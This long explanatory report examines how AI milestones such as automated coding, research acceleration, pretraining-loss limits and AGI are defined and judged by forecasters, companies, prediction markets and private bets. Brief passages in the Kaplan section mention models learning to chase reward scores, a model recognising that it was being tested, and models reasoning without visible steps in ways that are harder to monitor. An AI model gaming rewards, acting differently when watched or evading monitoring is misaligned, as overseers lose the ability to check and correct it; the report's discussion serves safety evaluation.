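The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines two of its milestones by what a company would prefer. The Automated Coder milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering (AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Another milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually all tasks.

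These definitions are much clearer than "AGI", and two forecasters who use them are probably forecasting the same thing. But they are hard for an outside observer to verify, because a company can keep both its people and its AI and never has to choose between them. A company with a thousand engineers might already have passed the Automated Coder milestone and be keeping them to supervise the AI. Its executives could also disagree about which they would choose. Before betting on these milestones, people would have to name someone to judge the company's preference and say what evidence that person will see.

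In August 2026 the group's three forecasters gave median dates for the Automated Coder of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also set out a simple model based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift is *u* today, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, it reaches a target *U* after

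*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)] months.

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. With these estimates, uplift would reach the target in 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which is May 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on today's uplift, and estimates of it varied widely. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The average answer in Anthropic's April staff survey was 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. So measurement error in this one input can shift the forecast by more than a year and a half, even if the model is right.

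The November update moved the forecasts much earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters think it will likely arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Their biggest single source was METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November was less than 4%.

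These forecasts for the Superhuman AI Researcher assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Three weeks later, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2028, someone will have to decide whether delays like these were "substantial" before anyone can score the forecasts. Bettors who use such a condition should define it numerically, for example as a pause of at least three months at two of the three leading companies.

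### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for self-improvement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in effect since July 2026. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

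In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Although the rule gives a number, a well-informed reader and the company that wrote the rule disagreed on whether the event had happened. The terms "plausibly attributable" and "expect" both leave a lot to judgment.

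The choice of baseline can decide the outcome. Suppose a company's index rises by 10 points in each of two years, by 15 in the third and by 24 in the fourth. The fourth year's increase is 2.1 times the average of the first three, but only 1.6 times the third year's. Cotra describes the baseline in METR's comparison as the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz describes it as March 2024 to October 2025.

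Anthropic's choice of the fastest earlier rate as the baseline is sensible because progress can accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Measured against a baseline from before that date, this speedup would count as part of an intelligence explosion.

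The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar. Its "critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (a progress multiplier of 5), sustained for several months. A lower level, "high", covers AI that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, refers to AI progress accelerating substantially from historical rates but gives no figure. Another of its levels covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at a comparable cost.

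A contract that borrows one of these thresholds should specify the version and date of the company's framework, since the company can rewrite it at any time. It should also specify who judges whether the threshold has been met, since otherwise each company would judge itself using evidence it doesn't have to publish.

### Twice the code, less than twice the progress

Coding output is easier to count than research progress, but it is an unreliable proxy because it can double while progress hardly changes. Even when AI doubles coding speed, researchers' total output rises by less. If they spend half their time coding, work that took ten hours now takes 7.5, so they get through 1.33 times as much.

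They still have to test their ideas, and the company has no more computing power for experiments than before. A simple economic model that gives labour and experiments equal weight has research advancing at the rate

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

With computing power fixed, the rate rises by a factor of √1.33, or 1.15. Better models come from both better methods and more computing power for training. If each normally supplies half of progress, overall progress rises by half of 15%, so doubling the speed of coding gives a progress multiplier of about 1.08.

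Speeding up everything researchers do, and not only their coding, has a larger effect on the same assumptions.

| Speed-up of all research labour | Speed-up in better methods | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Cotra works backwards through this kind of model. If better methods have doubled overall progress, the methods must be improving two to three times as fast, and labour must be four to nine times as productive. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and estimates a speed-up of very roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but both figures are uncertain, and a model with different weights would give different answers. AI that is good at choosing which experiments to run would also get more out of the same computing power.

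Human review can be a bottleneck, as can computing power. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people had to review all the code. A definition that is met when AI writes 90% of a company's code could therefore give a false positive at a company whose research has barely sped up.

### Why research speed is getting harder to measure

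Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their November post that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Public models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so comparisons with those people are becoming less useful for measuring further progress.

Newsroom America reports that the main question is how far progress on tasks a program can check carries over to work it can't, such as choosing a new research direction. Companies can use reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding because a computer can check the code immediately. A research direction may take months to prove good or bad, and by then the company may have replaced the model that chose it. METR has started to test judgment by having its own staff score the results. Sayash Kapoor called this a welcome change but thinks much more work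 is needed. Staff scores are slower to produce and easier to dispute than a pass or fail from a program.

These tests also measure public models rather than the speed of anyone's research. To infer research speed from the results, an observer needs to know how companies use the models, and the obvious way to find out is to ask their staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but relied on other evidence.

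*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes using many measures together, since none tracks automation perfectly. It suggests that outsiders start by using public sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power between uses. Companies could track how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes on capital rather than staff, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. For figures too sensitive to publish, it recommends that companies report confidentially to governments, with industry-wide totals perhaps made public.

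Public evidence such as headcount can be hard to interpret. If a company's research staff shrank by half while its models kept improving, that would strongly suggest automation. But a company might keep hiring during an intelligence explosion, or lay people off because it was short of money. Industry totals have a different weakness as a trigger, because they could hardly change even if one company were far ahead.

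### A limit on how well a model predicts text

Pretraining loss could avoid some of these problems, because it takes a single measurement and needs no human comparison. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of

−ln *p*,

where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

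On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers compare their models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. He argues that a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of text, and that most AI techniques only harness that intelligence. In Kaplan's summary of the plan, each company would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

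Loss has advantages as a trigger. 机器之心 lists Pachocki's reasons: one number covers a wide range of abilities, it doesn't saturate as easily as ordinary benchmarks, and it may provide warning of abilities that nobody has tested yet. Companies can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, a stage of training that may carry its own risks.

OpenAI published its losses along with the proposal. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted a line to the released models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until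 February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

In November, OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and more than two years to reach 0.68. An observer who trusts the figures can therefore estimate when the company will reach each level, though the estimate depends on whether the faster rate lasts.

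An observer can't tell from the scale what a model at a given loss will be able to do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a comment by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast by one well-placed person, and a limit set there could turn out to be far too early or too late.

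Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal. They want AI companies to agree on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits would be relative to people and could loosen as safety techniques improve and human capabilities grow. Altman and Brockman reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

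A limit defined relative to human ability needs a measure that shows where human ability falls. Pretraining loss doesn't show this, so an observer can't tell from a loss of 0.70 alone whether a model is slightly or vastly smarter than its makers. Somebody would have to test finished models to work out how loss relates to human ability, which brings back all the problems of ability tests.

### Kaplan's objections

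On 4 December Kaplan replied that loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. He objected mainly that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning, and supported this with OpenAI's own loss figures and the models' scores on Anthropic's index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
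| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. A definition based on loss would thus have missed much of the progress of 2024 and 2025. In 2026, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models started to fall several times faster without a matching acceleration in capability scores.

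Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. Ivanov used the loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models as a group gained 13.3. The ratio of the two gives an estimated 52% of progress left untouched, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

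If this held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so that gaining 20 points would take about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to closed models, especially if companies are subject to a limit. The open models improved at fixed loss while their developers were also free to lower loss. Developers who weren't free to do so would presumably put more effort into other improvements, so a limit might slow them by less than the estimate suggests. Ivanov points out that halving the speed could still be worthwhile, and may even be the right amount.

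Kaplan's next objection is Goodhart's law. A company near a limit would want its loss to look high, and it could easily arrange this by changing the last part of pretraining or the format of the test text. Customers don't choose products based on pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the company almost no harm. It could lower its score on a capability index only by making its product worse or lying about it.

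Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. A subtler trick would be to move 2% of a model's probability from real tokens to a dummy token that never appears in text. Every correct token would then get 98% of its previous probability, which would raise the loss by −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. That equals the whole width of Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 range, but the model would still rank all the real tokens in the same order.

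The remaining objection concerns safety. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. Misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the best at recognising that it was being tested. He also acknowledges evidence on OpenAI's side that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

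Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index applied after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain in it. Lorica also thinks AI's share of development work deserves at least as much attention as model performance. Kaplan's measures are closer than loss to what people worry about, but outsiders would find them no easier to check. Anthropic's index uses mostly private benchmarks, and METR had to withhold most of its best evidence on research speed. Checking them therefore depends heavily on another part of the proposal, evaluators who work inside the companies and can test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators.

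### What an outsider could check

Outsiders can currently check very little about the published losses. OpenAI measured its 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which nobody else can see. Anthropic used different text and different units, so its best internal model's loss of 0.225 can't be compared directly with the 0.732 of OpenAI's. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

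Even the shape of OpenAI's curve may mislead. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in it, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts the artefact but doesn't rule it out. The text is code, and recent models train more on code, so the curve might exaggerate general progress. Ivanov found that this mattered little for open models, whose losses on code, web pages and other text mostly moved together. OpenAI's models may also have written some of the code, which would make it easier for their successors to predict, but this is only a guess.

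A model's loss per token also depends on how the company splits text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a passage of 1,000 characters add up to 200. If the company splits the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 0.80 per token, but with 200 longer tokens it is 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters gives 0.20 in both cases. A rule should therefore specify loss per character, or per byte, on named text.

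In principle, an independent tester could run the same test at every company. The tester would collect text written after the models' training data ends, as Ivanov did, take it into each company, and run it on the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The public product would be unsuitable because later training has changed it. The tester would have to confirm that the company had handed over the model it really uses, and inspect the end of pretraining for tricks like the dummy token. The tester would also need fresh text each time, since a company that had seen the old text could prepare to do badly on it.

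Without such a test, outsiders can still look for contradictions. If a company reported a flat loss for a year while its small, cheap models got much better at everything, outsiders would have reason to question the report. They couldn't prove it wrong, though, since reinforcement learning might explain the improvement.

### Whom a loss limit would bind

The companies have not yet agreed on any limits, so the following is inferred from the published figures. A common limit would first constrain the company with the lowest loss. Suppose the limit is 0.70 on a shared scale, company A is at 0.71 and company B is at 0.78, and both lower their loss by 0.156 a year. A reaches the limit in a little over three weeks, and B in about six months. In the meantime, B closes the gap in pretraining, while A can improve only by other means. A company that is behind would benefit from the limit even if its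 own loss never came close to it.

Companies that are good at reinforcement learning would lose less than those that rely on large pretrained models. If company A kept 75% of its speed at a fixed loss and a rival kept 35%, the same rule would slow the rival far more. These figures are the ends of Ivanov's interval, which describes uncertainty about an average, and nobody has published such figures for individual companies.

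It is hard to tell whether a limit would favour OpenAI or Anthropic. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, OpenAI's lowest published loss among its mainstream and internal models fell from 0.904 to 0.732, and Anthropic's fell from 0.279 to 0.225, a drop of 19% for each. If the limit were a percentage cut from each company's mid-2024 level, both would therefore reach it at about the same time, but they use different test texts, which could hide a large gap between them.

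Kaplan's preferred measure might bind his own company, Anthropic, before it binds OpenAI. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scored three points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's in the public one. This possibility is some reason not to dismiss his objections as self-interest, but the comparison leaves out OpenAI's best internal model, for which Anthropic had no score.

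Enforcement would also be uneven. If a developer publishes the pretrained version of its model, anyone with enough hardware can measure the loss, so the developer couldn't easily misreport it. A closed company could misreport its loss until an evaluator with inside access caught it, and a company that never signed up would face no limit.

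## Writing the criteria: forecast questions, markets and bets

A time horizon, growth rate or loss figure can settle a forecast or bet only after someone has written rules for using it. The best-known rules for AGI come from Metaculus, a public forecasting site where about 1,800 people have forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. Metaculus still listed the question as open on 26 October 2026, more than seven weeks after Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived, partly because of a criterion involving a 1984 video game.

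### Four tests for one system

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily pass.

1. The system reliably passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. (In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the answer is the trophy.)
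3. It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, counted three of the four criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

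All three passes are open to challenge. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored 78% on Winogrande, the harder test set that the question gives as an example, and that GPT-4 scored 87.5%. GPT-4 scored 700 on SAT mathematics, where it needed about 600, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't count the SAT exams in it. There are probably more than the nine allowed, because OpenAI trains on much of the internet.

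In GPT-4.5's best-known Turing test, held in 2025, judges chatted with it and with a real person for five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. But Metaculus staff read the Loebner criterion as requiring informed judges who try to expose the machine. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this would make the test the hardest of the four, since no one is working against the machine in the other three. The Loebner contest itself can't settle the question because it last took place in 2019, before the question opened.

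Even if all three passes count, they belong to three different models, and the question requires a single system. That system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays. The rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs, and it was useful in 2020, when the programs that were good at Atari games could do nothing else. A current model could presumably repeat what its three predecessors did, but somebody has to run it on all four tests and publish the results. Companies have little reason to test their models on Winogrande or a 1984 game because customers don't ask about either.

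The question can resolve without a demonstration. Under the wording quoted by Our World in Data (2023), a "confident credible statement by its developers" that an existing system meets the criteria is enough. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

The question resolves to the first date on which the system and its capabilities "are publicly described", which excludes secret systems. The date can be backdated, because judging can come after the announcement. If the three voters decide in 2028 that GPT-6 Astra met the criteria all along, the question could resolve to September 2026. Forecasters seem to have allowed for this. In the October copy, a quarter of their combined probability fell before 23 September 2026, already a month in the past, though some of it may have come from forecasters who had not updated.

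### The stricter question

Seven months later, Barnett (2020) set harder tests in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio as well as text, and uses judges who actively try to identify the machine. Given suitable robot arms, the system must also assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. On MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. It must also solve 90% of interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark on the first attempt.

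Manifold, a site where people bet play money, copies these rules in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The question resolves at the first of three events: a demonstration that a system meets all the criteria, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by a committee of three. A credible statement by the developers could therefore settle the stricter question too.

The medians have moved a good deal in a year.

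| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the median forecast in early December was 15 April 2030, almost three years earlier than in June. The median for the weak question was two years away in October 2025 and still two years away in June 2026, although AI had improved a great deal in between. The Decoder reported that the median had earlier moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, but January 2026 passed with the question still open.

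These dates make more sense as forecasts about four tests than as forecasts about AGI. In 2020, a program that could hold a conversation, resolve pronouns, do school mathematics and learn a video game seemed certain to manage almost anything else a student could, because no such program existed and people who can do all four can usually do much more. Language models then learned the first three mainly from text, but still could not finish a week's work. Their ability to learn a video game remained unproven, for reasons that had less and less to do with intelligence.

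The weak question could therefore have produced a false positive in 2023 if someone had trained a chatbot to play one more game. It could also be producing a false negative now, since Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems without settling a question about easier mathematics.

Barnett's question has similar problems. All its tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be useless as an employee. But a system that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't put a model car together. The MMLU requirement also has a flaw that wasn't known in 2020. When a group led by Aryo Gema rechecked part of the benchmark in 2024, it found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, so a system that knew virology perfectly might miss the 75% mark.

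Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a bet on whether the market's creator, after seeing the system that settles Barnett's question, will feel comfortable calling it AGI. In April 2026 the price implied a 76% chance that the creator would not. Very little play money was at stake, and the market replaces four imperfect tests with one person's judgment, but traders had to consider how far the criteria were from the idea of AGI.

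Nobody knows how many forecasters have read the criteria, and how many are answering the title with their own notion of AGI.

### Markets that wait for an announcement

A market can avoid the effort of specifying and running tests by asking whether a company has announced that it has created AGI. Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based prediction platform, has a market on whether "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces" this by 31 December 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) reproduces the rules. The main source is official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket gave the market a C for clarity, partly because no rule settles which source takes precedence if the two disagree.

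Kalshi, an American exchange, has a longer rule for a similar market on any company, public or private. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing in a cryptocurrency wallet, reproduces the rule. The announcement "must explicitly state" that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Claims of "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" systems do not count. At least two of the listed business news sources must have covered the company. Kalshi can verify the outcome from the company, American securities filings or any of 19 news organisations. Kalshi's separate market on OpenAI has one sentence of rules and OpenAI as its only source, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*.

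| Market | Deadline | Price | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 12% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2027 | 15% | April 2026 |
| Kalshi, OpenAI | Before 2030 | 44% | April 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2029 | 64% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2030 | 71% | June 2026 |
| Kalshi, any company | Before 2031 | 73% | June 2026 |

The prices for an OpenAI announcement before 2027 had hardly changed since 2025, when The Information reported them at 11% to 15%. Strangely, the prices for an announcement by any company imply only a 7% chance (2 in 29) that one would announce AGI during 2030 if none had done so before. Perhaps few people trade the later dates, or perhaps traders think the term "AGI" will have gone out of fashion by then.

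The events of September 2026 show how much the wording matters. Brockman is clearly an official representative of OpenAI, so a Polymarket trader could argue that his "I think we're there" was an announcement. Another could reply that he made no formal declaration. Kalshi's any-company rule leaves much less to dispute, because "Welcome to the AGI era" does not explicitly state that OpenAI has developed AGI, and Huang's "AGI has arrived" doesn't name a company.

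Kalshi's rule is better drafted, but it measures an announcement, which the company controls. OpenAI could settle all three markets by posting one sentence on its website. It could also build a machine that outperforms everyone at everything and call it superintelligence, in which case traders who were right about the technology would win nothing. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a small case of such control, in which Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether the company would say them.

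To turn the price into a probability of the event itself, an observer needs two more numbers. Write *P* for the probability that the company really builds AGI by the deadline, *a* for the chance that it announces AGI if it has, and *b* for the chance that it announces AGI if it hasn't. Then

price = *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*, so *P* = (price − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

If the price is 12%, *a* is 50% and *b* is 10%, then *P* is 5%. If the company is more reluctant to use the word, so that *a* is 20% and *b* is 5%, the same price gives a *P* of 47%. Nobody outside the company knows *a* or *b*, and both could change if its legal department became more or less cautious.

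Employees will know before anyone else that an announcement is coming. The Information reports that companies are scrambling to stop staff from betting on confidential information, and Kalshi's rules ban trading by anyone who has it. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate. That is probably true here too, but the price would only become a more accurate forecast of whether a company will issue a press release.

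### Two bets with names attached

Private bets can have more careful rules, because the two people bound by the rules write them together. The oldest well-known one dates from 2002, when Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes, $20,000 in total, go to a charity of the winner's choice.

Their rules specify almost everything that Turing left out. Three judges each hold a two-hour text conversation with each of four candidates, a computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours. Each judge then says which candidates are human and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer passes if it convinces at least two of the three judges that it is human and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people. The rules also define "human" to exclude anyone with a brain implant.

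The ranking condition is harder to meet than it looks. If the judges could not tell the computer from the people, it would be as likely as any of them to finish near the bottom. Its chance of meeting the condition in one round would be only somewhat better than even, so Kurzweil would want more than one attempt.

The bet runs until the end of 2029, and GPT-4.5's success in five-minute chats doesn't settle it. A later Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), has similar terms, with two-hour conversations and judges who are experts on the failings of AI. In early 2025 the median forecast was 7 February 2029, which would let Kurzweil win by less than a year. The middle half of the forecasts ran from July 2026 to November 2033, so the odds were close to even.

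Marcus and Brundage bet on their ten tasks at the end of 2024. If AI systems can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If they can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. A panel of judges decides who wins. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, though he may have had other reasons for offering them.

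Seven of the tasks are things that many competent people do, at least within their own professions:

- following the plot of a new film
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing short biographies without making anything up
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing a legal brief without invented cases
- producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
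- turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The other three tasks are to produce a book of Pulitzer quality, a screenplay of Oscar quality and a scientific discovery of Nobel quality, all with little or no human help. Brundage needs eight tasks, so he must win at least one of these three even if AI does all seven of the others. The outcome may therefore depend on the panel's opinion of a screenplay. Asking for quality rather than an actual prize was wise, since Nobel committees often wait decades to honor a discovery, but it leaves the hardest judgment to the panel.

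The bet is open until the end of 2027. The evidence so far needs interpretation even on the easier tasks. A judge could count Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 towards the video-game task, or object that small turn-based puzzles are not "almost any new video game". The terms also refer to AI systems in the plural, which seems to let one system watch the film and another write the code. Metaculus's single-system rule would forbid that.

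### Five ways the wording goes wrong

The most common fault is an undefined word. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes a *State of AI Report* each autumn, with predictions for the next twelve months that he grades a year later. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define it. Benaich's grading is otherwise strict. When a prediction has several conditions, he counts them all, and he gave the previous year's ten predictions two hits, five partial hits and three misses. He can't grade "AGI 2027" this way because it has no stated conditions.

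Lee contrasts this with the LEAP panel, a group of experts and skilled forecasters whose definition requires AI to beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median date was 2050, while Metaculus's forecasters gave 2033 at about the same time. The two groups are made up of different people, but much of the 17-year gap could come from their definitions, which readers can compare.

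Writers who name a test often add "or comparable". Barnett's question accepts the Ferrari model "or the equivalent", without saying what makes another task equivalent. A flat-pack bookcase also has parts and instructions, but a robot might assemble one years before it could assemble the model car. Writers have good reason to allow substitutes, since the exact model may go out of production. A better rule states which properties matter and accepts any kit that has them, for example at least 200 parts and an assembly time of at least ten hours for an adult.

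Some tests never take place. On Manifold, a trader in a market on the year of AGI sold out after concluding that it was unlikely that anyone would hold the Turing test or build a leading model that would pretend to be human. A judge can unmask most chatbots by asking for something that the developer has trained them to refuse, so a model might fail for years because of its refusals. Whoever writes the rule can pay for the test in advance, or name a substitute that applies if nobody has run the test by a certain date. Kurzweil and Kapor's version needs only 24 hours of interviews, which is cheap for a bet of any size.

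When the rules don't name a judge, people put off arguing about who decides until money depends on it. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to pay out if AI met the Metaculus criteria and "industry experts" agreed that it had. One trader wanted to bet but refused those terms, because industry experts are biased. They also rarely agree, and the market had no rule for counting their opinions. The market's creator could have named three judges and two reserves in five minutes.

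The remaining fault is relying on a source without saying what happens if it disappears or changes. A Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad was to be settled using maps from the Institute for the Study of War. Hours before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket paid out, the advance vanished from the map, and the institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. AI benchmarks are at least as fragile, as the revisions by ARC Prize and METR show. A rule can require that a result stay up for 14 days, that someone archive a copy, and that a named second source be used if the first is gone.

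People who write criteria can't foresee every edge case. Astral Codex Ten describes how people bet more than $100 million on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit, and he wore a jacket that nearly qualified as one. It includes a proposal to have language models list the edge cases, since people find that work tedious. A Manifold market on AI events already uses AI in a similar way. When a trader asked what "announcing AGI" meant for Elon Musk's company xAI, an AI replied that it required an explicit claim by an authorised representative, for instance in a press release or on a verified company account. That is clearer than Polymarket's rule for OpenAI, but people who had already bet might not have agreed to it.

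### Paying forecasters before anyone knows the answer

A forecast about 2040 can't be scored this year, however well the question is worded. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked an AI forecasting service whether the frequency of colds would halve by 2040, and the service gave a 7% chance. Waiting 14 years to check wasn't practical, so the post compared this with the answer from a rival service, which gave 8.8%.

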